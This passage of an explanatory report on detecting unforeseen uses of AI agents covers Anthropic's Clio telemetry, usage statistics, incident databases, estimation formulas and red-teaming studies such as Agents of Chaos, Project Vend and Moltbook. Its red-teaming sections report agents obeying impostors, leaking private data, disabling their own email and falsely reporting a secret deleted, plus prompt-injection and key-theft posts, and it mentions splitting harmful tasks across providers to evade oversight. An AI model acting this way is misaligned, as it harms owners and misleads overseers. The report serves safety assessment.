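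In both tests, the researchers supplied the broad subjects in advance. The results are therefore good evidence that Clio can sort conversations into known categories, but weak evidence that it would separate a new kind of use from the old ones. When Clio had to create its own headings, most were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics under a heading that also covered troubleshooting technology. An unfamiliar use could easily go unnoticed under such a mixed heading.

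Staff also compared 200 real conversations with Claude's summaries and judged 96 percent of the summaries accurate. The main problem was that summaries of long conversations on several topics sometimes left out requests, though they usually kept the most harmful ones. Agents often produce long records too, so a summary could omit the one unusual thing an agent did.

To audit Clio's privacy protections, Tamkin and colleagues ran 5,000 real conversations through it. About 10 percent of the original conversations contained details that could identify a person or a small group, compared with about 1.5 percent of Claude's summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions. The auditor was an AI model that had been right on 98 percent of 1,237 test examples, so it may have missed some identifying details.

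A team at Imperial College London has since tested the privacy protections, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). The team spent two weeks trying to identify users from published clusters and failed, though it did link one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially, which will protect privacy but make rare uses even harder to find in the published data.

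The Imperial team was checking data from a pilot in which groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 conversations without seeing any of them. The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations it studied, people handed consequential tasks to Claude, often when they wanted legal or financial guidance. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves. A threat model that assumed this would need revising.

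Anthropic also reports from the pilot that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and that the mistake is hard to catch because nobody can read the originals. If a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one even when nothing went wrong, so Anthropic recommends letting it answer "nothing notable". Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading clusters.

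### Abuse that no single conversation reveals

In September 2024, Anthropic's staff noticed a large cluster of requests from many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request looked like ordinary marketing work and broke no rule. Staff investigated the accounts, found an automated network producing spam to manipulate search results, and removed it.

Tamkin and colleagues describe a similar case in which many accounts used the same elaborate prompt to draw Claude into sexual role-play. The system grouped the conversations by meaning, so it also caught messages whose wording varied too much for a simple text search. In a third case, unusual traffic led staff to accounts reselling access to Claude.

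For safety work, Anthropic runs Clio without the minimum cluster sizes or the final privacy check, and a few authorized staff can trace a cluster back to individual accounts. These staff can see small clusters that outside researchers cannot. Anthropic does not automatically ban people for appearing in a cluster, since innocent people may have sent similar requests.

Staff can also use Clio to test other safeguards. They compared how worrying Clio rated each cluster with what Anthropic's automatic misuse detectors decided. The detectors often missed sexual content in translation requests. They flagged only 31 percent of the conversations in one cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged conversations about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

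When Anthropic released a feature in October 2024 that let Claude operate a computer desktop, it ran Clio on a large sample of conversations that used the feature to search for harms that testers had not anticipated. Tamkin and colleagues say the results helped refine the company's safeguards, but they do not describe any new kind of harm. They also ran Clio on political conversations before the 2024 US elections, and most of what they removed was ordinary campaigning work that the rules already prohibited. The published cases are good evidence that Clio can uncover known abuses in hidden patterns, but much weaker evidence that it can uncover an abuse nobody had thought of.

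### What the data show about agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running code or sending a message) from customers who connect their own software to Claude. Nearly half were for software engineering. Claude classified 73 percent of the actions as involving a person in some way and 0.8 percent as irreversible. Anthropic treats the 73 percent as an upper limit because Claude sometimes counted a person as involved when nobody was.

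The same study found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, typically worked for about 45 seconds per turn before stopping. The longest one in a thousand turns lasted more than about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, although the figure then fell somewhat. New users let the agent act without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A threat model that assumes a person approves every step would match the product's default settings but not the way many experienced users work.

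Some of the clusters looked very much like always-on agents. In one, agents checked the health of computer systems at intervals, and in another they monitored email and alerted staff to urgent messages. Anthropic published these findings in February 2026, seven months before OpenAI launched its dots. An assessor who read the findings could have started studying the risks of giving an agent a mailbox without imagining the product. A more unusual cluster involved moving containers of metallic sodium around a laboratory, but Anthropic could not tell which of the cluster's riskier actions were real rather than tests or simulations.

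OpenAI's data show how quickly such use can spread. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, increased more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1 percent in December 2025 to 25.6 percent by May 2026. These percentages depend on a model's estimates of how long tasks take, and on a small sample of users who let OpenAI train on their data, but moderate errors would not account for so large an increase.

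| | Individual accounts | Organizational accounts | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of active ChatGPT or Codex users who used Codex in the past 28 days | Under 1% | 17.3% | Nearly all |
| Codex's share of the text generated by the two products | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Share of Codex users who never ran two agents at once during one week in June | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |

A company's records cover only its own products. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) instead examines about 177,000 publicly available tools that people have built for agents. A published tool is evidence of what agents may soon be able to do, whichever company's model runs them. But a published tool may have no users, and the sample misses tools that organizations keep private. The paper also cites data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models. Programming accounted for 58 percent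 of the text processed there, which is consistent with Anthropic's finding that software dominates.

### What company records leave out

When someone runs a downloaded model on a private machine, the developer usually receives no record of how it is used. This unrecorded use probably differs from the use developers can see, because people who expect a company to ban them have the most reason to avoid its servers. For example, the extremists McGuffie and Newhouse worried about in 2020 would probably choose a copycat model without safeguards. Sampling more ChatGPT or Claude conversations would not correct for their absence.

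AI companies also agree not to keep some customers' data. Anthropic excludes certain trusted organizations with such agreements from Clio, even for safety work. Its published studies of conversations leave out business customers on its Team and Enterprise plans. These exclusions protect confidential information, but outsiders therefore know less about how a bank or hospital uses Claude than about how people use it for hobbies and homework.

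Outsiders know even less about use inside the AI companies, which often precedes similar use elsewhere. Johnston and colleagues found that OpenAI's staff were using Codex in the second half of 2025 much as outside organizations were using it in mid-2026. The top 1 percent of users on the staff had agents running for a combined 71 hours a day, or about three agents around the clock. OpenAI's staff are unusual, since they have no limits on use and know the products well, but their habits could still give assessors several months' warning. The summer 2026 test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems was also internal, so monitoring customers would not have revealed it.

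Publishing data on internal use is harder because it can expose commercial secrets. METR could share the main conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions covered confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee internal agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data.

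A user who splits work across providers leaves each one with only part of the record. Someone using the method that Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt demonstrated in 2024 could send the innocent-looking part of a task to one company's model and the plainly harmful part to another's. The first company would have nothing suspicious to investigate. Even one company's records can be fragmented, and Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate requests from its customers' software into one session. If the accountant's agent saved the stranger's hidden instruction in one run and sent the tax returns in another, an analyst might never connect the two.

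Publication takes time as well. The outside groups in Anthropic's pilot studied conversations from April and May 2026, and the company released the results in August. Its own safety staff can work much faster, but other companies, regulators and the public have to rely on what it publishes. A use that doubled every month would be about eight times as common after a three-month delay.

### What incident databases add

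Records of conversations seldom include what happened afterwards. When an AI agent deleted a company's live database in July 2025, its log would have contained a deletion command much like many harmless ones. People discovered the damage only when they noticed that data was missing.

Incident databases record uses of AI that have caused harm or nearly did. The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, takes its reports largely from the news. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs another that automatically scans news articles. An entry can cover harm involving a privately run model or a victim who has never used AI. An entry on Arup's loss of $25 million to fake colleagues on a video call can record the victim, the method and the cost even if nobody knows which software the criminals used.

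An incident database can also preserve a single strange case that Clio's minimum cluster size would remove from published results. One well-described accident may be more useful for finding new forms of use than many more ordinary conversations. An assessor can often also learn from an incident report which safeguard failed and add that directly to a threat model.

Incident reports are a poor guide to how common a harm is, since most reporting is voluntary and publicity affects which incidents are recorded. Suppose reported accidents with agents rise tenfold in a year, while telemetry shows that use of agents rose fivefold. Reported accidents per use have doubled, but an analyst would still have to find out whether agents had become more dangerous or journalists had become more interested in them.

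Governments could reduce the dependence on publicity by requiring reports. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. But the definition covers only very serious events, so the theft of one accountant's tax returns would not qualify.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

Even an incomplete record can be used to estimate how much is missing from it. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed one method while breaking codes in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. Suppose an analyst has *n* records and sorts them into types of use. If *f*₁ of those types occur exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next record will be of a new type is:

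P(new type) ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

To see why, imagine removing one record at random and treating it as the next to arrive. Its type would be new only if no other record shared it. That is true of *f*₁ of the *n* records, so the chance of picking one is *f*₁/*n*. Types that occur once therefore help estimate how likely the next record is to be of a new type. If nearly every type occurs many times, the analyst has probably seen most of what is there.

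Suppose 200 types occur exactly once in 1,000,000 records. The chance that the next record is of a new type is 200/1,000,000, or 0.02 percent. At that rate, about 2,000 of the next 10 million records would be of types absent from the first million. The number of new types would be smaller, because several of those records could be of the same type.

Outsiders cannot calculate this from the usage studies, because the formula counts types that occur only once, and the published results leave those out. Anthropic drops small clusters, so a task that only one customer performs never appears. Johnston and colleagues used a fixed list of tasks and excluded everything labeled "other" when they calculated how common each task was. Someone who applied the formula to either set of published categories would count no such types and wrongly conclude that nothing new was likely to appear.

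A company could do the calculation privately, but it would need to sort the records very accurately. If Claude misread one record in 1,000 in a way that made it look unique, a million records would contain about 1,000 false one-off types as well as the 200 real ones. The estimate would rise from 0.02 percent to 0.12 percent. The estimate also depends on how finely the analyst divides the types, since "answering email" could count as one type or thousands.

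Sometimes the analyst has a particular use in mind and finds no sign of it. The rule of three then gives a limit on how common it could be. As in the earlier calculation for rare uses, the chance that *n* independent records all miss a use with share *p* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 percent gives the largest share that is still reasonably consistent with finding nothing:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

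If a million records contain no instance of a use, the analyst can be 95 percent confident that it occurs in fewer than about three records in a million. A service that handles a billion requests a month might still receive up to 3,000 such requests in that time.

The upper bound is higher if the detector misses cases. If it catches only 31 percent of them, the share that Anthropic's detectors flagged in the role-play cluster, the bound is about 10/*n* rather than 3/*n*. The records also have to be independent, and requests from one account usually aren't. If a million records come from 10,000 accounts, and each account either always does something or never does it, the analyst effectively has 10,000 observations. The bound then rises from three in a million to three in 10,000.

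### Why the formulas fail for new inventions

Better data could fix most of those problems, but both formulas also assume that future records come from the same distribution as past ones. The Good–Turing formula estimates what share of current use belongs to kinds that already exist but haven't been recorded. When someone invents a new use, the distribution changes, and earlier records contain no information about when that will happen or what share of use it will account for.

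The rule of three has the same weakness. Checking 100 million records instead of one million makes the upper limit on a use's past share 100 times lower, but the analyst can't use that limit to predict what will happen once someone releases a product that makes the use possible.

The OpenAI figures show how quickly such a limit can become outdated, even for an existing use. Suppose an analyst had looked at 100 individual Codex users in December 2025 and found that none had given it a task worth eight hours of human work. The true share of users who had was 2.1 percent, so a sample of 100 would have included none of them about 12 percent of the time. The rule of three would have given an upper bound of about 3 percent, which was correct for December. By May the true share was 25.6 percent, more than eight times that bound.

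Other measures of use have changed quickly too. Anthropic found that the share of Claude Code sessions spent on debugging fell by nearly half over seven months, while people increasingly had the agent run software, analyze data and write documents. OpenAI reports that the number of non-developers using Codex through organizational accounts has grown 189-fold since August 2025. A sample taken before new users arrived is a poor guide to what they will do, because they bring new tasks.

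An analyst could try to allow for this by counting how often new uses have appeared and projecting that rate. If four had appeared in each of the past three years, four more next year would be a reasonable guess. But 12 is a small sample, and a cheaper model or a new way of connecting software could change the rate. The projection also wouldn't show what the four new uses might be, so nobody could design safeguards for them from the number alone.

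### Noticing new uses sooner

Telemetry can still shorten the time between when a use first appears and when somebody notices it. How much time it saves depends on the sample and on the smallest cluster that analysts can see.

Suppose a company handles 500 million conversations a month and its analysts study 250,000 of them, or one in 2,000. The sample size is what each group in Anthropic's pilot studied, and the other numbers in this example are invented. If a cluster needs at least 50 conversations to be kept, a use will typically appear only once it reaches about 100,000 conversations a month. A harmful use that starts at 100 conversations a month and doubles every month will take about ten months to get there. If the company publishes its findings three months later, outsiders will learn of the use more than a year after it began, when it has reached roughly 800,000 conversations a month.

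Safety staff who work without a minimum size could do better, but a random sample of 250,000 conversations would contain only one of this kind when there were 2,000 a month. Reaching that number would take between four and five months, and a single conversation in the sample would be easy to overlook.

They would gain far more by examining a narrower set of conversations. Suppose the new use depends on a feature the company has just released, which is involved in 200,000 conversations a month. At 2024 prices, running Clio on all of them would cost about $100. The first month's data would include all 100 harmful conversations, which would make up one in 2,000 of the total instead of one in five million. Anthropic did something similar with computer use in 2024. The approach works best when a company knows it has just changed what its model can access or how long that model can run, and it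 helps less when a customer invents a new use for an old feature.

For those cases, the Good–Turing formula can help detect new uses. If a million records usually contain about 200 types that appear only once and that number suddenly rises to 1,000, people are probably doing something new, even if nobody yet knows what. Misread records matter less here if the error rate stays about the same from week to week. Authorized staff could then read some of the unusual records and check who started each action, what the system had access to and who else might be affected.

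Noticing a new use earlier helps most when the harm grows with the number of people involved, as it did with spray cans. If a use doubles every month, noticing it a month earlier halves the number of cases that occur before the company can respond. Earlier notice helps much less when a use does its worst damage the first time, because the company may discover the use only from the record of the disaster.

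## Red-teaming new ways of using AI

Monitoring comes too late for a use that does its worst damage the first time. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm to find its weaknesses. It lets people cause that first failure themselves, in a place where it should do little damage.

### Testing a model and testing a workflow

Most safety tests start from a list of harms. A tester picks one, such as help with malicious code, sends the model several hundred requests for it, and counts the refusals. A company can then compare the refusal rate between models or check it against a threshold.

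Open-ended red-teaming starts without such a list. When the system is an agent, testers need to examine the model together with its tools, its memory, the other agents it deals with and the people who can contact it. For the accountant's agent, a team could fill a mailbox with messages from invented clients, connect the agent, leave it running for a week and invite colleagues to write to it. Some would play confused clients and others thieves, but nobody would tell them which harm to look for.

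The team has to decide in advance what the agent can access, who counts as its owner, and who can switch it off. It also has to decide what counts as a finding, because no list sets the criteria for passing. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) counted a weakness in the underlying model only if it affected the safety or security of people using the system. The study looked for failures that appear when a model gains memory, tools, ways to communicate and authority to act for someone.

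One well-documented case is enough to show that a system can fail, whereas showing that it is safe takes a great deal of evidence. However, the team cannot learn from one case how often the failure would happen.

### Twenty researchers and six agents

*Agents of Chaos* is the fullest published example. Its six agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to files, messaging apps, a long-term memory and a scheduler. Each agent could run commands on its own virtual machine and had an email account and access to a group chat. It could also rewrite its own operating instructions, which were stored as text files. Four agents used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

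The agents began by emailing greetings to members of the lab. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks in early 2026 trying to break them. Shapira and colleagues describe eleven cases, the last of which they ran after the two weeks were over. Ten were failures of some kind:

| Kind of failure | What happened | Could a chat test have shown it? |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying people other than the owner | Agents carried out most such requests, and one handed over records of 124 emails | No, because a chat has only one user |
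| Disclosing private information | An agent revealed its fictional owner's Social Security number, bank account and medical details | Only if somebody had pasted the details in |
| Disproportionate action | An agent disabled its own email program to protect a secret | No |
| Runaway use of resources (two cases) | Two agents exchanged messages for at least nine days; in another case, an email server stopped working | No |
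| Interference by the model's provider | Replies on politically sensitive subjects broke off with an error | Yes |
| Giving in to pressure | An agent made larger and larger concessions and stopped answering people who were not involved | The concessions, but not the effect on other people |
| Accepting an impostor | An agent took a stranger for its owner and deleted its own memory and settings | No |
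| Spreading harm (two cases) | An agent passed a stranger's rules to another agent, and later emailed a false accusation to all its contacts | No |

In the remaining case, one agent taught another to download research papers. That is useful, but agents can pass on bad practices in the same way.

A chat test would also have missed the difference between what agents reported and what they had done. The agent that disabled its email program reported that the secret was gone, but its owner found the message still in the online mailbox. A tester who saw only the agent's reply would have recorded a success, so testers need to check the files and accounts directly.

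In a shared conversation, an agent mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare the two. Shapira and colleagues point out that such failures have no equivalent when an agent works alone, and that no common tests for them exist.

The paper also describes five failed attempts. Agents refused to forge an email's sender, alter stored messages or broadcast malicious instructions. In another attempt, one agent warned a second that a researcher's requests looked suspicious, and the second became more cautious. These results are encouraging, but several researchers had tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. The paper does not record every failed attempt, so readers cannot calculate a success rate from it.

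The number of testers matters for the same reason that sample size matters when looking for rare uses. If each of 20 testers has an independent 5 percent chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 64 percent. If each has a 1 percent chance, that falls to 18 percent. Testers who share a profession will probably think of similar attacks, which lowers these chances.

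Some of the findings also sound worse than they were. The nine-day conversation used about 60,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), which would cost 90 cents at an assumed price of $15 per million. It is still worth recording because nothing in the system would have ended it, and the same fault could be expensive in an agent that pays for things.

The exercise tested unattended agents less well than its setup suggests, because people started most of the actions and OpenClaw's scheduled tasks often failed to run. It did expose the agents to many people with conflicting wishes, a situation the accountant's agent would also face.

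### A shop and a simulated market

In 2025 Anthropic ran a longer trial with real goods, putting a version of Claude in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic concluded that the agent made too many mistakes to run the shop successfully. The agent lost money, sold tungsten cubes at a substantial loss and claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

In a second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company used newer models, gave the shopkeeper better tools and added another agent as its chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80 percent after the chief executive was added, so a test that counted only discounts would have shown an improvement. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and the shop gave up the entire payment with each one. The chief executive rejected more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight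 times as many.

Anthropic notes that the AI shopkeeper and its AI boss used the same underlying model and shared many of its blind spots. Anyone who uses one AI system to check another could face the same problem. Requiring the shopkeeper to research prices and delivery times before making an offer helped much more than giving it a boss.

The trial also revealed a problem that probably no one would have listed beforehand. An engineer proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that a US law from 1958 bans onion futures. A threat model could include the more general risk that agents make contracts their owners don't know are illegal.

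After many months, Anthropic's staff had largely stopped trying to trick the AI shopkeeper because it had come to seem normal. Anthropic then brought in reporters from *The Wall Street Journal*, who found new ways to get free goods. A company that relies on volunteer testers should expect to need new ones, and a month with few reported problems may only mean that the current testers have lost interest.

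Researchers can also simulate a market before real customers use it. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates one in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses, such as Mexican restaurants. The agents can search, send messages, make offers and pay. Under ideal search conditions, the best models came close to the best possible result for customers, but they did much worse as the market grew.

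All the models also strongly favored the first offer they received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as advantageous as good quality. Such a market can harm people even if nobody attacks it, because customers would get worse meals and good restaurants could lose business to faster ones. A test of one shopping agent on an ordinary website would probably miss this, because the website doesn't compete to answer first.

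### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened on January 28, 2026. It looked like the discussion site Reddit, but only agents were supposed to post, while people watched. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Moltbook Exposes Risky AI Behavior*, most of the site's activity came from agents running on OpenClaw, which the software engineer Peter Steinberger developed.

OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals to work through a list of tasks. *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw*, an analysis by the security company Irregular, explains that joining Moltbook meant adding a task to fetch the latest posts and respond to them. The agent read what strangers had written, often on a computer where it could also access its owner's files and passwords.

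In the grid of 81 forms of use, this arrangement differs from the accountant's always-on agent only in that it deals mainly with other AI systems. A team working through the grid would have reached this combination, but it might not have guessed that so many people would try it for fun.

More than 150,000 agents registered on Moltbook within 72 hours, and the site soon claimed 1.5 million. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million, or roughly 88 agents each. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that nothing stopped one person from registering a million agents or from posting while pretending to be an agent. Many registered agents did little or nothing, and *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) counted about 185,000 active ones.

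Moltbook's founder said AI had written all of the site's code. Wiz found that anyone could read and change the site's database, which held private messages, access keys for all 1.5 million agents and about 35,000 email addresses. Wiz reported the problem on January 31, and the site fixed it within hours. Until then, a stranger could have rewritten posts that thousands of agents were about to read.

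### How much of it was real

Moltbook became famous for posts in which agents founded a religion, declared humanity obsolete and proposed a private language. The evidence suggests that people were behind most of these posts, though many observers took them as signs of what AI systems do when left alone.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to estimate which agents were acting on their own. An agent on a schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person who tells an agent to post can do so at any time. Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between an account's posts by the average interval. An agent that posts every four hours on average, with a standard deviation of one hour, would score 0.25. Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores above 1 as a sign of human influence.

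Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 percent appeared autonomous and 54.8 percent appeared to be under human influence. The rest fell in between. Li traced six episodes that had spread widely online, and none clearly began with an autonomous agent. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several popular screenshots either came from people's marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist.

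The percentages are less certain than the general finding. Shapira and colleagues found that OpenClaw's scheduled tasks often failed to run during the same weeks, so an agent could easily have posted irregularly without anyone steering it. Li's other signs of human involvement, such as promotional language, also did not match the timing. However, accounts with irregular timing were the first to return after a 44-hour shutdown, when owners had to log their agents in again by hand, which supports the method.

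A post written by a person can still harm an agent that follows the instructions in it, though a faked manifesto is not much of a danger. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) examined 228,684 posts from Moltbook's first 17 days and classified 18.28 percent of them as toxic, manipulative or malicious. The malicious posts included scams, attempts to steal passwords or access keys, and attempts to get agents to install untrusted software.

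| Category | Posts | Share of all posts |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic, such as insults and harassment | 8,453 | 3.7% |
| Manipulative, such as false authority or urgency | 29,449 | 12.88% |
| Malicious, such as scams and theft | 3,378 | 1.48% |
| Harmful, but not assigned to a category | 513 | 0.22% |

A language model sorted the posts, and people reviewed about 400 of them. Most disagreements were about the manipulative category, which 10a Labs warns may be too broad. Excluding that category would lower the harmful share to about 5 percent. Cybersecurity experts checked the malicious category separately, so its figure of 1.48 percent is probably the most reliable for a threat model.

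Even that figure does not measure harm, because 10a Labs did not examine whether any agent obeyed the posts. The share of posts is also a poor guide to the number of attackers. Two spam campaigns, probably the work of one operator, produced 7,179 posts, including 4,999 in one minute. An assessor would learn more from how many agents read a malicious post and what those agents had permission to do.

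People also shaped agents' behavior through the instructions they wrote for them. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that strict rules in these instructions changed behavior overnight, including the amount of spam, while milder guidance had little effect. A threat model for such a network should therefore include anyone who can change many agents' instructions at once.

### Warnings that came before the product

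Researchers had described many of the underlying dangers years earlier. In 2019 David Manheim, who later worked on *Agents of Chaos*, wrote about "accidental steering", in which several systems together produce an outcome that none of them aimed for. In 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues showed that attackers could take over applications built on language models by hiding instructions in outside content. A 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues divided the risks from groups of AI agents into conflict, collusion and failures to coordinate.

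By the standard used for the 2018 misuse forecasts, these researchers foresaw the general type of problem. Someone who had read all three works would have known to worry about agents reading strangers' text and influencing one another, but would still have had to guess that thousands of people would send assistants with access to their private files to a public forum.

Nolan (2026), *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, quotes George Chalhoub, a professor at University College London, calling Moltbook "a live demo of everything security researchers have warned about". In the same article, the programmer Simon Willison says three conditions are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with outsiders. An assessor could have checked for all three without having heard of Moltbook.

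However, the published red-teaming took place after the products were released. Wiz examined Moltbook three days after it opened. *Agents of Chaos* tested OpenClaw when it was already popular, and one of the agents in the study posted on Moltbook. Roytburg (2026), in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*, reports that the AI researcher Gary Marcus warned about OpenClaw before Wiz published its findings, but people were already using OpenClaw by then.

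If a two-week exercise had begun the day Moltbook opened, 150,000 agents would have joined long before it ended. Meta had agreed to buy the site by March 10, less than six weeks after it opened, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). Irregular argues that this speed changes the threat model, because a flaw in the shared platform quickly becomes a flaw in every agent connected to it.

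### Can testers get ahead of the market?

Building a prototype no longer takes a large company. If one person can have AI write a social network, a safety team can do the same and fill it with test agents. Bansal and colleagues built their market while most shopping agents still dealt with websites made for people, and they released the software so others could try different rules. A team could use similar software to test the care home's kitchen agent from the earlier example, including what happens when a supplier runs out of bread.

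Red-teaming works best for a use that somebody has already imagined. The team still has to choose what to build, because a two-week trial of each of the grid's 81 cells would take more than three years. Horizon scanning can narrow the choice to a few arrangements that seem both likely and dangerous. A prototype may then reveal features that the grid left out, such as an agent mistaking its own messages for another's.

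A prototype also lacks the large, varied group of people who would use the real product. Anthropic says that simulations "only get you so far", which is partly why it opened a real shop. Moltbook attracted cryptocurrency promoters and scammers who hoped to make money, but researchers have little reason to spend weeks perfecting a scam. Paying outsiders for each new kind of failure they find would give them some of that motive. Thousands of simulated agents would add scale, but if they all use the same model, they may behave more alike than real people would.

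Testing among real people again risks harming outsiders. Although the machines in *Agents of Chaos* were isolated, the agents had working email accounts, and one publicly named six researchers without their consent. Fictional clients and a private copy of the forum would have prevented that, but would also have made the test less realistic. That tradeoff seems right for early trials, since many failures appear without public involvement.

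A finding is useful only if somebody changes the threat model or the product because of it. Shapira and colleagues matched their results to five of the ten entries on OWASP's 2025 list of weaknesses in language model applications, so developers already have categories for many of them. Failures between agents are easier to lose track of. Companies' frameworks scored no higher than 10 percent on processes for finding new risks, and a team without such a process may have nowhere to record what it learns from an alarming case study.

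The team can start by describing the case in the five parts of a threat model. For the nine-day conversation, the asset is the owner's computing budget, the actor is a person with no authority over the agents, and the pathway is a request with no stopping point. The harm is a growing bill, and the missing safeguard is a limit on time or spending. An engineer can add that limit and repeat the trial to see whether it works. If the problem does not recur, the result gives only an upper bound on how often it occurs, and only for the setup the team tested.

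## Limiting harm from uses nobody foresaw

A red team can test only uses that somebody has already thought of. Assessors could therefore spend less effort on predicting uses and more on making decisions that people can correct once a harmful use appears. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, made the best-known case for this approach in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*.

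### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge argued that controlling a technology is difficult and quite often impossible. Early on, when people could still control it, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) repeats his example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how they designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the problems with lead in gasoline. Today the effects are obvious, but cars have become entrenched, Collingridge's term for when so many other things depend on a technology that it is hard to change.

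He did not expect better forecasting to help, because he thought, as Rosenberg later did, that people deciding about a young technology act in ignorance rather than ordinary uncertainty. He advised them to prefer "corrigible" decisions, where they can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and where the mistake does only minor damage that they can soon repair. The accountant would be making a corrigible decision if she tried an agent for a month on copies of a few files, but not if she moved all her records into a format that only the agent's maker can read.

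According to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Collingridge thought that long lead times, large units, heavy investment and dependence on specialized infrastructure made a technology inflexible. He applied these criteria to nuclear power and the US space shuttle, among other cases. A chatbot meets few of them, since its maker can replace it overnight, but the data centers it runs on meet most of them.

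Croy objects that correctability costs money, as Collingridge admitted, and that nobody can estimate the cost while a technology is new. In 1908, for example, nobody had the means to monitor air pollution from cars or any reason to try. Mistakes are inevitable but may be too small to justify an expensive system for correcting them. Croy also thinks the advice to keep options open is empty without some prediction, because every decision closes some options and opens others, and only the good ones are worth protecting. When a problem is urgent, as with the search for an AIDS cure, a less flexible approach may be reasonable.

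Keeping a decision correctable is worth its cost, *C*, if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *L* is the extra loss if a mistake comes to light too late to correct cheaply and *p* is the chance of such a mistake. If *C* is $1 million and *L* is $50 million, *p* has to exceed 2 percent. Croy is right that this requires a prediction, but a company can judge that the chance of some serious mistake exceeds 2 percent without knowing what the mistake will be. Estimating *L* is harder, and nobody could have done it for CFCs in 1930. The objection is therefore strong against costly precautions but fairly weak against cheap ones.

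Croy proposes the more modest rule that at least some of the options under development should be corrigible. Genus and Stirling object that Collingridge never explained how to identify in advance the people a technology will affect. The accountant's clients, for example, could not object to her agent if they did not know it existed.

### Releasing in stages, with a way back

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter people excessively. It began restoring the previous version three days later. OpenAI had not predicted the problem, but it could reverse the update because it ran the model on its own servers and still had the old version.

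OpenAI had also tried the update on a small number of users before the full release, and they seemed to like it. People enjoy flattery, so a trial that measured whether they liked the replies was unlikely to expose it. Releasing a product in stages limits how many people a mistake can reach, but someone still has to look for signs of harm.

The size of each stage also matters. If an agent seriously harms one in 10,000 users each week, a first stage of 50,000 users will produce about five cases in a week, while a first stage of 50 million will produce about 5,000. If the agent harms one user in a million each week, the smaller stage has only about a 5 percent chance of producing a case in any given week. Harm that arises when very large numbers of agents interact, as they did on Moltbook, may not appear in a small stage.

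Staged release delays the benefits for everyone outside the first group, and competitors may not wait. While OpenAI was releasing GPT-2 in stages in 2019, two computer science graduates published their own version of the full-sized model. A product can also become hard to withdraw once people depend on it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. Some of the protesters were emotionally attached to the model, which suggests that a product can become entrenched even when no infrastructure depends on it.

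Withdrawing a product does not undo harm that is complete the first time it happens. A stranger who has the accountant's tax returns will still have them after the company shuts down the agent. A short trial also does not reveal slow harms, such as the cancers that appeared in young women more than a decade after their mothers took DES.

A developer also cannot withdraw a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, once they are public. The developer can publish a safer version but cannot make people delete the old one.

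### Protecting what could be lost

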